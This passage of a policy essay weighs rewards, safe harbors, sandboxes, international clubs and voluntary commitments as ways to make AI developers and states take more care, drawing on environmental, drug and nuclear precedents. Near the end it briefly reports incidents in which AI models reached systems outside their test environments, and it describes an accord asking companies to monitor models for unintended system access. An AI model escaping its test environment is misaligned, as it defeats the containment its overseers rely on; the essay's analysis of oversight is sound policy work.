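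The department has approved hundreds of products and services, so the protection attracts applicants. It is much harder to tell whether it has made anyone safer, because large attacks are rare. The best-known attempt to use the law followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue and the gunman's hotel, asked courts to declare that it owed the victims nothing because the concert's security company had SAFETY Act certification. The law requires the department to declare an attack an act of terrorism before the protection applies, and it had not done so for the shooting. MGM later settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on its argument.

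A safe harbor for AI catastrophes would be just as hard to evaluate, because the government might certify developers for decades without learning whether its standards had prevented any catastrophes.

### Would insurance prices still track risk?

Weil and Arnold's warning about insurance applies most to the stronger designs. If a safe harbor blocks nearly all claims, the premium falls to almost nothing and stays there even if the risk doubles. The insurer then has no reason to inspect the developer, so only the certifier does, and it loses no money when it is wrong.

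Supporters reply that legal certainty would persuade companies to accept outside checks they would otherwise refuse. They argue that a certifier with access to a developer's records would protect the public better than an insurer relying on a questionnaire. Ball adds that developers could compare the two systems and choose between them. But developers would compare their own costs, and a system can cost them less because it leaves victims to bear more of the harm.

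Legal protection is less of a threat to care when a developer has little insurance and faces weak lawsuits, because the developer already has little financial reason to be careful. The threat is greater for everyday harms that insurers already cover. The SAFETY Act shows one way to protect sellers while preserving a financial incentive for care. It requires them to carry insurance and keeps them liable up to its limit, so an insurer still has money at stake.

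For AI, this would mean combining a certificate with compulsory insurance and capping damages above the insured amount. Ball's threshold version does the reverse, because it removes liability for smaller harms, which insurers can price best, and may leave it in place for disasters whose damages developers cannot afford to pay.

### Faster review as a reward

Regulators that approve products can offer faster review instead of legal protection. Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given priority review vouchers to companies that win approval for certain drugs against neglected tropical diseases. Congress later extended the program to drugs for rare childhood diseases and medicines for emergencies such as biological attacks. A voucher cuts the FDA's target time for reviewing another drug from about ten months to six. The company can use or sell the voucher, and buyers have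 paid between $67 million and $350 million.

The vouchers cost taxpayers little and don't lower the evidence a drug needs for approval. But GAO reported in 2020 that the few studies of the vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development. Drug companies told GAO that vouchers had influenced their decisions, though for most the vouchers were one factor among several.

Some vouchers rewarded work that had already been done. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that India had approved in 2002. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million. The law required only that the drug be new to the United States, so this was another case where the incentive added little to what would have happened without it.

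A transferable voucher would be especially problematic for AI, because a careful developer could earn it for safety research and sell it to a careless one, which would then get the faster review. A government could prevent this by making the voucher nontransferable, but the voucher would then be worth less.

The FDA also tried rewarding companies for good general practice. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, for a pilot that would "pre-certify" makers of medical software. It planned to assess a company's culture and quality controls, then review its individual products more lightly. This resembles Ball's idea of certifying developers rather than models.

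The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it could not implement the approach under existing law. It had tested the method on few products, so the pilot produced little evidence on whether software from well-run companies was safer. A company's procedures could be an even weaker guide to safety in AI, where a developer with excellent procedures can still train a model with abilities it didn't expect.

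Faster approval also gives developers no incentive where they don't need approval, and the United States has no general licensing law for AI models. But *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Ball's newsletter, argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing program had become a licensing system in practice. Officials had withdrawn public access to an Anthropic model, and OpenAI appeared to have limited another at the government's request. According to the essay, nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

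Faster approval could be a powerful reward in such a system. If a month's delay costs a developer $500 million, as in the earlier example, a month's head start is worth more than most proposed tax credits. But developers can respond only to requirements they know. If the standards are secret or undecided, developers have more reason to lobby officials than to improve their tests.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government temporarily waives some rules or doesn't enforce them. It raises care only if the trial's supervision and conditions protect people better than the suspended rules did.

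The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, originally by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during a sandbox trial, but it must still compensate anyone it injures. This liability preserves much of the incentive to take care that full immunity would remove. At the end of the trial, the company receives a report that other regulators should take into account, which gives it another reason to cooperate.

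Utah's AI office negotiates with each company and can agree to reduce penalties or waive state rules for a year, with a possible extension. In an agreement announced in January 2026, Utah let the startup Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. That condition is specific and easy to check, which is an advantage of negotiating over one product.

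Texas allows trials of up to 36 months and requires quarterly reports. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Companies could ask the White House science office to waive or change federal regulations for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. An agency that did not answer within 90 days would lose its chance to object, so an understaffed agency could give up a safeguard by default.

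Most research on regulatory sandboxes concerns finance, where Britain opened one in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that companies that entered the British sandbox were more likely to survive and raised about 15 percent more capital after entry than comparable companies that had not yet entered. Investors seem to have valued the regulator's attention, or the clearer rules that came with it.

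These results make sandboxes look attractive to startups, but funding and survival do not measure customers' safety. A company could survive because it had a better product or because it faced fewer rules. Frontier developers have less to gain than startups, since they already raise billions of dollars and their main products do not usually need a waiver. Sandboxes are better suited to particular uses, such as prescriptions, than to addressing the risk that a general-purpose model causes a catastrophe.

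### Europe's code of practice

The European Union offers lighter treatment to frontier developers. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and in July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

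Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the EU AI Act, but have to show in their own way that they comply. The European Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, and could take their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the rules if they acted in good faith but had not fully carried out the code in the first year. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

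Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by the time the duties took effect in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign either.

Fairly modest benefits were therefore enough to attract most leading Western developers to the code. It is too early to tell whether the code made their models safer, because the Commission's power to fine them was due to begin only in August 2026. Several had already published safety frameworks, so part of the code rewards existing practice. It is more likely to add to that practice by having developers send safety reports to the European AI Office, bring in independent evaluators and report serious incidents, because these commitments let outsiders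 check work that companies had mostly judged for themselves.

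## Whether selective incentives can move sovereign states

A state that refuses to join a treaty has no higher law it must still obey, whereas Meta refused to sign Europe's code of practice but remains bound by the EU AI Act. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) traces this to the system of sovereign states that followed the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, in which every international agreement is essentially voluntary. Any reward for a state therefore has to come from other states, and each of them would rather leave the expense to the others.

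### What changes when the contributor is a state

Nordhaus uses carbon prices, the amount polluters pay per ton of carbon dioxide, to show how little states do on their own. If ten equal countries each consider only their own climate damage, each sets its price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all ten. Given the real sizes of countries' economies, the average is about 12 percent of the best level. Voluntary alliances barely help, because in the same simple model ten equal countries settle into five pairs, which raises the price only to a fifth of the best level. Larger groups fall apart because each new member raises the price that all members must charge, which increases how much a country saves by leaving.

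States contribute more when the contribution also benefits them directly. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) point out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that allies keep larger forces when those forces bring them private benefits. Portugal, for example, raised troops to keep Angola, and those troops may also have strengthened NATO. Guarding AI models against theft is similar, since it protects a country's own companies and also keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. Delaying a powerful model brings a state much less private benefit, so other states would have to offer more to secure a delay.

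A payment that would easily persuade a company might not persuade a government that expects AI to decide future wars, because the government will weigh any delay against its own security. Other states would also struggle to check what they had paid for. Unlike a company audited by its regulator, a government can keep foreign inspectors out, and it has military reasons to do so.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

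The most successful treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It combined a penalty for staying out with a payment for joining.

The treaty penalized nonmembers by restricting their trade. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main chemicals from nonmembers in 1990 and to stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals. A nonmember could avoid the bans without joining if it proved that it met the treaty's limits.

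The payment comes from the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover developing countries' compliance costs. According to its *Pioneering environmental change*, the fund approved $4.49 billion between 1991 and 2025 and has supported projects in 144 countries. That averages less than $130 million a year.

India had planned to expand its production of CFCs, but it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 in response to its shrinking export market and members' promises of payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

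*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why countries believed the trade threat. When some countries restrict a chemical, production tends to move to those that don't. Enforcing the ban would have protected members' industries from this shift, so members would have gained from it. The threat was so credible that members never had to carry it out.

Barrett also describes unusually favorable conditions for protecting the ozone layer. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. A developer that gives up a dangerous AI model has no equally profitable safe substitute to sell.

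Compliance was also easier to check than it would be for AI. Governments can count chemicals at the border, and scientists can measure them in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure. Researchers used air measurements to discover that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen after 2012, and to trace much of the increase to eastern China. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

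Even this treaty has trouble financing its rewards. The fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of it was new money, allAfrica reported after the meeting. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set the previous three-year budget at $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions.

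### Nuclear technology as a reward

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promises countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as power and medicine, if they agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

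A country that receives this reward can use the reactors and trained engineers to build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that assistance makes a weapons program cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will work. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

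India never joined the treaty, so its test shows the danger of the technology rather than a failure of the treaty's inspections. Some countries may also seek civil assistance because they already want a bomb, which would make the assistance look more harmful than it is. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argues that these programs attract foreign scrutiny and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. Both findings could be right, because assistance helps a country build a bomb, while continued dependence on foreign suppliers gives it a reason not to.

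South Korea is an example of that dependence. In the mid-1970s, the United States threatened South Korea's reactor financing and the wider security relationship, and South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. It relied on American troops for its defense, so it stood to lose much more than electricity. North Korea, which had no such protector, agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

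Suppliers also weakened the incentive to join the treaty in 2008, when they opened civil nuclear trade to India even though it had nuclear weapons and had never signed. They valued India as a large market and strategic partner more than they valued reserving the reward for members.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would all charge at least an agreed carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. A tariff on only carbon-intensive goods would affect too little trade to persuade many countries to join. He tested four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent in a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

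| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on nonmembers | Regions that join (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

In one example, the carbon price is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out, mostly because other countries' emissions cuts reduce its climate damage. It would lose $1.2 billion by joining, so it would not join. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining.

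That large gain comes from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining nonmembers, so it would disappear once everyone had joined. If every other region were a member, a 2 percent penalty tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff penalty stays the same. In the simple version of the model, cutting emissions four times as much costs 16 times as much. An AI club would face the same limit. The threat of losing access to chips might persuade a country to require audits, but not to give up a model it considers vital to its defense.

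### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nordhaus assumes that new trade rules would forbid nonmembers to retaliate. If nonmembers retaliated anyway, the tariff would hurt members too, and members might not impose it. Barrett adds that more severe threats are usually less believable, and that countries may see a harsh penalty as illegitimate and start a trade war. Nordhaus also warns that the benefits must be worth the danger to the world trading system.

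Barrett compares two penalties. In 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had broken trade rules by taxing imported steel. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But it could demand an easier target for that period or miss the target again. The European threat worked because the European Union, rather than the United States, would impose the penalty and had a reason to do so.

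Withholding AI chips hurts the country that imposes the penalty more than Nordhaus's tariff would, because its chipmakers lose sales. They lose little when chips are scarce, because they can sell to other buyers, but when chips are plentiful they will press their government to allow the sale.

### What an AI club could offer

A few governments could run such a club, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

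Chips are valuable to almost every country, but a supplier can't easily take them back after delivery. If a member breaks its promises, it is easier to cut off its access to cloud computing, where the chips stay in the supplier's data center, or to models that run on a developer's servers. A government may refuse to depend on either for that reason. A club could also give members' AI companies easier entry to its markets, which would matter most to countries whose companies want to export.

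Testing expertise adds the least to a member's AI capability, and it would help a government that wants to regulate AI but has no specialists. But keeping it from nonmembers would leave dangerous models untested. The Montreal Protocol handled a similar problem sensibly. It required members to discourage exports to nonmembers of technology for making the banned chemicals, but exempted technology for recycling or replacing them. An AI club could likewise reserve chips for members and share safety tests with everyone.

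### What chip deals have required so far

The United States has already used chips to influence other governments, though mainly to prevent theft and keep countries away from Chinese technology.

| Arrangement | What it offered | Main conditions or aims |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | About 50,000 advanced chips for most countries, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement | Matching American policy on export controls, technology security and clean energy |
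| American AI Exports Program, ordered in July 2025 | Packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with federal financing | Export controls and cybersecurity; less reliance on rivals' technology |
| Gulf licenses, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, each for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Cooperation on chips and the minerals they need | Secure supply chains among partners |
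| H200 chip sales to China, rules of January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for chips that Washington had previously blocked | Limits on volume, checks on buyers, and a 25 percent cut for the US government |

None of these published terms makes access depend on testing models for catastrophic risks or limiting dangerous development. The security conditions, like the Pentagon's planned standards for AI suppliers, could help prevent theft without making the models safe. A 2024 agreement accompanying Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 came closer because it included commitments on responsible AI, but it covered two companies rather than a country's whole industry.

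The closest thing to a safety club is a network of government testing bodies that nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. It offers them no chips, and a government loses little by staying out.

American export policy has also changed too quickly for access to chips to be a dependable reward. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A government has little reason to spend years setting up an AI testing agency for a benefit that may be withdrawn within months.

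### A reward that adds to the danger

Compute has the same drawback as nuclear technology, in that the reward itself can increase the risk. Suppose a country's AI industry has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and this risk grows in proportion to its compute. To join the club, the country adopts safeguards that halve the risk from each unit of compute. If membership also triples its compute, its risk rises to 1.5 percent. Membership reduces the risk only if:

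growth in compute × share of the risk that remains < 1

If the country had triple the compute, the safeguards would have to remove more than two-thirds of the risk from each unit of compute to make the country safer than before.

The comparison changes if the country could get compute elsewhere. If a rival supplier would have doubled the country's compute without asking for safeguards, the country's risk outside the club would be 2 percent, so joining at 1.5 percent is an improvement. But a country with a good alternative also has less reason to accept the club's conditions, so compute has the least influence in the cases where it is safest to offer.

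Risk does not closely track compute, because a country that runs existing models in its hospitals adds little catastrophic risk. A club could therefore offer cloud access for running approved models and require separate permission for large training runs. Cloud providers could enforce this limit better than chip sellers because they know how much compute each customer uses. This arrangement would suit countries that mainly want to use AI, but not those trying to build the most powerful models, whose restraint matters most.

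### The countries that need chips least

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If risk were proportional to computing power, a club that recruited every country except these two and halved the risk from each member would reduce global risk by only 5 percent.

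The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its best chips, so in principle those two could attach safety conditions to what they supply. But neither is in a good position to make demands, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and ASML's machines contain American parts that give Washington some control over their export.

China has more reason to want foreign chips, but it also wants to stop depending on them. After the US government allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. Since they discouraged purchases of a chip offered without safety conditions, they are unlikely to accept burdensome conditions to get chips.

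The most valuable thing the United States and China could offer each other is their own restraint. As with the competing developers in the earlier example, each country would lose much less by delaying if its rival waited too, and neither would need more compute in return. Either could end its restraint if the other cheated, but it might not find out, because neither will readily let the other's inspectors into data centers that do military work.

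## Whether incentives work without a mandate behind them

A government that offers a company a reward can also threaten to regulate it, but no outside body can make that threat to the United States or China. The threat of regulation may explain much of what voluntary programs have achieved. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the most effective environmental programs depended on community pressure and the prospect of binding rules. If the same is true of AI, Arbel's rewards will be weakest while Congress is unwilling to regulate, which is when he most wants to rely on them.

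### How a threat changes the decision

A background threat is the prospect of regulation, enforcement or lawsuits for those who decline a voluntary program. A developer that faces no threat compares joining with doing nothing. One that expects a rule compares joining with the expected cost of that rule, and joins if:

reward + (fall in the chance of a rule × cost of the rule) > cost of the program

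Suppose a safety program costs a developer $30 million and offers a $10 million reward. With no threat of regulation, the developer declines. But if a rule would cost it $100 million, and joining lowers the chance of that rule from 40 to 10 percent, joining also saves it $30 million in expected costs. The total benefit is then $40 million, so the developer joins.

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this choice in 1998. As Coglianese and Nash summarize it, firms do more voluntarily as the threat grows, and both sides save money compared with a mandate, but the public may get less protection. If the program removes 4 points of risk, the rule would remove 10, and the program lowers the chance of the rule from 40 percent to 10 percent, the average reduction is 4 points without the program and 4.6 with it. If the rule had started with a 60 percent chance, the average reduction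 would have been 6 points without the program and still 4.6 with it. A voluntary program is therefore better for the public when a rule is unlikely, which is also when companies have the least reason to join.

Avoiding regulation is itself a public good for the industry. If each of ten developers lowers the chance of a rule by 3 percentage points by joining, for a total of 30, joining saves a single developer only $3 million, so it declines. Coglianese and Nash cite some evidence of this in Climate Challenge, a US program for electric utilities, where late joiners seemed to free-ride on early ones. A government can avoid the problem by directing the threat at individual companies, for example by inspecting nonmembers more often.

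### Why companies joined 33/50

The EPA's 33/50 program offered little except recognition, but its participants had other reasons to cut their toxic releases. Before launching it, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals it targeted under the Clean Air Act. Companies that joined could start early and choose their own methods. According to Coglianese and Nash, firms made larger cuts in states where environmental groups had more members, perhaps because regulation was more likely there. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that chemical companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future liability and compliance costs.

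The EPA had also promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would enforce the law the same way whether or not a company joined. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), Innes and Sam found that participants did receive fewer inspections and enforcement actions, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. Participants' main reward therefore depended on existing regulation, since fewer inspections only benefit a company that would otherwise be inspected more.

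Later studies did not settle how much pollution the program prevented. Innes and Sam found reductions mainly in 1991 and 1992, but Coglianese and Nash cite a 2007 study in which most of the reductions credited to the program came before it began. Sam, Innes and Khanna found that joining led companies to adopt a stricter environmental management system, which then reduced their releases. If so, some of the benefit could have lasted after the publicity ended.

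These studies cannot fully separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the program. A planned rule threatens every company that uses the chemicals, so it may also have led nonparticipants to cut their releases. Comparing participants with nonparticipants would then understate the threat's effect.

### Stronger and weaker regulators

Experience abroad also suggests that voluntary programs need capable regulators. Coglianese and Nash report that Mexico tried a voluntary program for its tanneries because regulators could not enforce mandatory rules, but the same weaknesses undermined the program. Chile's agreements with industry worked better, which researchers credited to its fairly strong environmental regulation and to clear targets, monitoring and penalties. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

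Enforcement can also increase effort beyond the legal minimum. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that when regulators fined polluters, many plants already below their legal limits cut their discharges further, even when the fines were for other plants. A rewards-only policy would not produce this effect.

But the environmental programs mostly offered small rewards, so they do not show that every incentive needs a threat. Britain's tax relief increased research without a threat to regulate companies that did none. A large enough payment can replace the threat in the condition above. In the example, the developer would join without a threat if the reward rose from $10 million to a little over $30 million.

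### Promises without penalties

An industry can also respond to public pressure by setting its own rules. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a program that required members to adopt codes for safety and pollution. In its early years, the program had no outside audits or effective penalties.

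In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. They used data on American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program.

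The same two researchers also found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and can kill its workers, while toxic air mostly harms people nearby. AI developers may likewise keep promises about reliability, which their customers value, more faithfully than promises about risks to strangers.

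Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to find, report and correct their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

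This suggests that a stronger threat does not always help. A government that threatens to prosecute a developer unless it joins may get little more than a signature, while regular inspection of the whole industry seems to make commitments more sincere. The finding about poor records also supports the coverage argument for binding rules, because the least careful developer may break its promises even if the government persuades it to join.

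### What an ordinary inspection achieves

Some of the evidence for enforcing mandatory rules comes from random selection, which voluntary programs lack. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

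Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or companies' chances of survival. Their data came from workers' compensation claims, which employers can suppress. But minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so suppression should have reduced the number of claims more than their cost, whereas the cost fell more.

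OSHA's recognition program rewards its members by exempting them from inspection. If an inspection would reduce injuries at a member by as much as it did in California, exempting that member means losing that reduction.

The study tested the enforcement of existing rules, not whether a new rule was worth adopting. California's inspectors also looked for well-understood hazards, such as missing machine guards. The list of hazards at an AI developer would be much less settled, so inspections there could have a smaller effect.

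### When a penalty slows useful work

Models by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his coauthors give a reason to prefer rewards. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), developers race for a large prize, and each either does its safety work or rushes. A developer that rushes moves *s* times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Over time, developers copy whichever approach pays more. In a short race:

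rushing is better for the developers as a group if risk < 1 − 1/s

rushing spreads if risk < 1 − 1/(3s)

If rushing makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are about 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, developers rush even though they would all gain more by being careful.

Two careful developers, for example, can each expect half the prize. If both rush, they collect it 1.5 times as fast but run a 50 percent risk of losing everything, so each averages 0.375 of the prize over the same period. A developer that rushes against a careful rival runs the same risk but wins the whole prize, leaving the rival nothing, so it averages 0.75. Each is therefore tempted to rush, whatever the other does.

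Han, Pereira and colleagues added incentives to this race in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021). Penalties slow developers that rush, and rewards speed up careful ones. Penalties help when rushing harms the group, but they suppress harmless innovation when the risk is below the lower limit. Rewards avoid this problem and, in several scenarios, make development both safe and faster.

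This supports Arbel's worry about premature rules, but "harmless" here means harmless to developers, because the model includes only their gains and losses. If each disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize, rushing would be worthwhile overall only below a risk of about 3 percent, instead of 33. The model also leaves out the possibility that a reward that speeds up development could leave less time to discover dangers.

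A later paper by the same group, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), proposes a compromise in which developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, but other developers or an institution can punish those that break one. In the model, this produces good outcomes at every level of risk in a short race, because developers with safe reasons to move fast can decline to commit. None of these results comes from data on companies, and they depend on someone being able to see when a developer has broken its commitment.

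### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary AI program of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four things:

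- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord offers signatories no money, contracts or legal protection. They can cite it when customers ask about safety, and they will meet regularly to develop standards, which lets them influence practices that a later law might adopt. According to the text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

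The agreement states no penalty for breaking it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises the agreement and no government body certifies compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and decide with that auditor what to test, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there.

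The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking its public promises. This would resemble the enforceable commitments in Han's model. But the promises are vague enough that a breach would be hard to prove, unless a company failed to do something basic, such as hiring an auditor. The threat also applies only to companies that signed, which gives cautious companies a reason not to sign the next accord, or to make their promises even vaguer.

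### What has happened since September

On October 4, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later the force's vice chair, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, said the alternative to a federal framework the public trusted was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers.

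The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Its work will include coordinating enforcement and writing guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If that guidance treated a good outside audit as a reason for leniency, it would provide some of the legal reward the accord lacks.

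On December 3, officials and signatories agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies are to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for their controls by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor saw anything important.

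The timing fits the theory of background threats, because the companies set these dates a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It also fits simpler explanations. Working out details usually takes a few months, and the companies had their own reasons to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

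The accord also doesn't show what companies will do without a mandate. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, so their promise to hire an auditor mostly means doing early what they would soon have to do anyway. The threat of a federal mandate is weaker, because Trump, who could veto a bill, has said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

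Anthropic had voluntarily made a much more costly promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

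Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research.

A developer that spends an extra month on testing falls behind if its rivals keep releasing models, and Anthropic's promise to pause had the same problem. Anthropic had no reward for pausing, and no rule would have made its rivals pause too. A developer in that position could abandon its promise even if it valued safety as much as before. Amodei's call in November for mandatory testing is consistent with the company's explanation, but also with a less flattering one, that Anthropic had more to lose from a pause as its business grew.

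The pledge's removal and the accord are too little evidence for a general rule about voluntary safety, because both involve a handful of companies in a single year, when capabilities, elections and publicized incidents were all changing what those companies expected. Anthropic could also still pause without having promised to. But its removal of the pledge shows that a developer can withdraw an expensive voluntary commitment before the situation it was written for arises, so a government that counts on such commitments needs a way to penalize withdrawal.

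### Which should come first

One option is to set a legal minimum and pay for safety effort above it. It suits precautions that regulators can already describe and check, such as protecting models against theft. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* offers some theoretical support, because minimum safety requirements in its model raise investment by both AI providers and their business customers. Very strict requirements cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so regulators cannot use it to decide how high the minimum should be.

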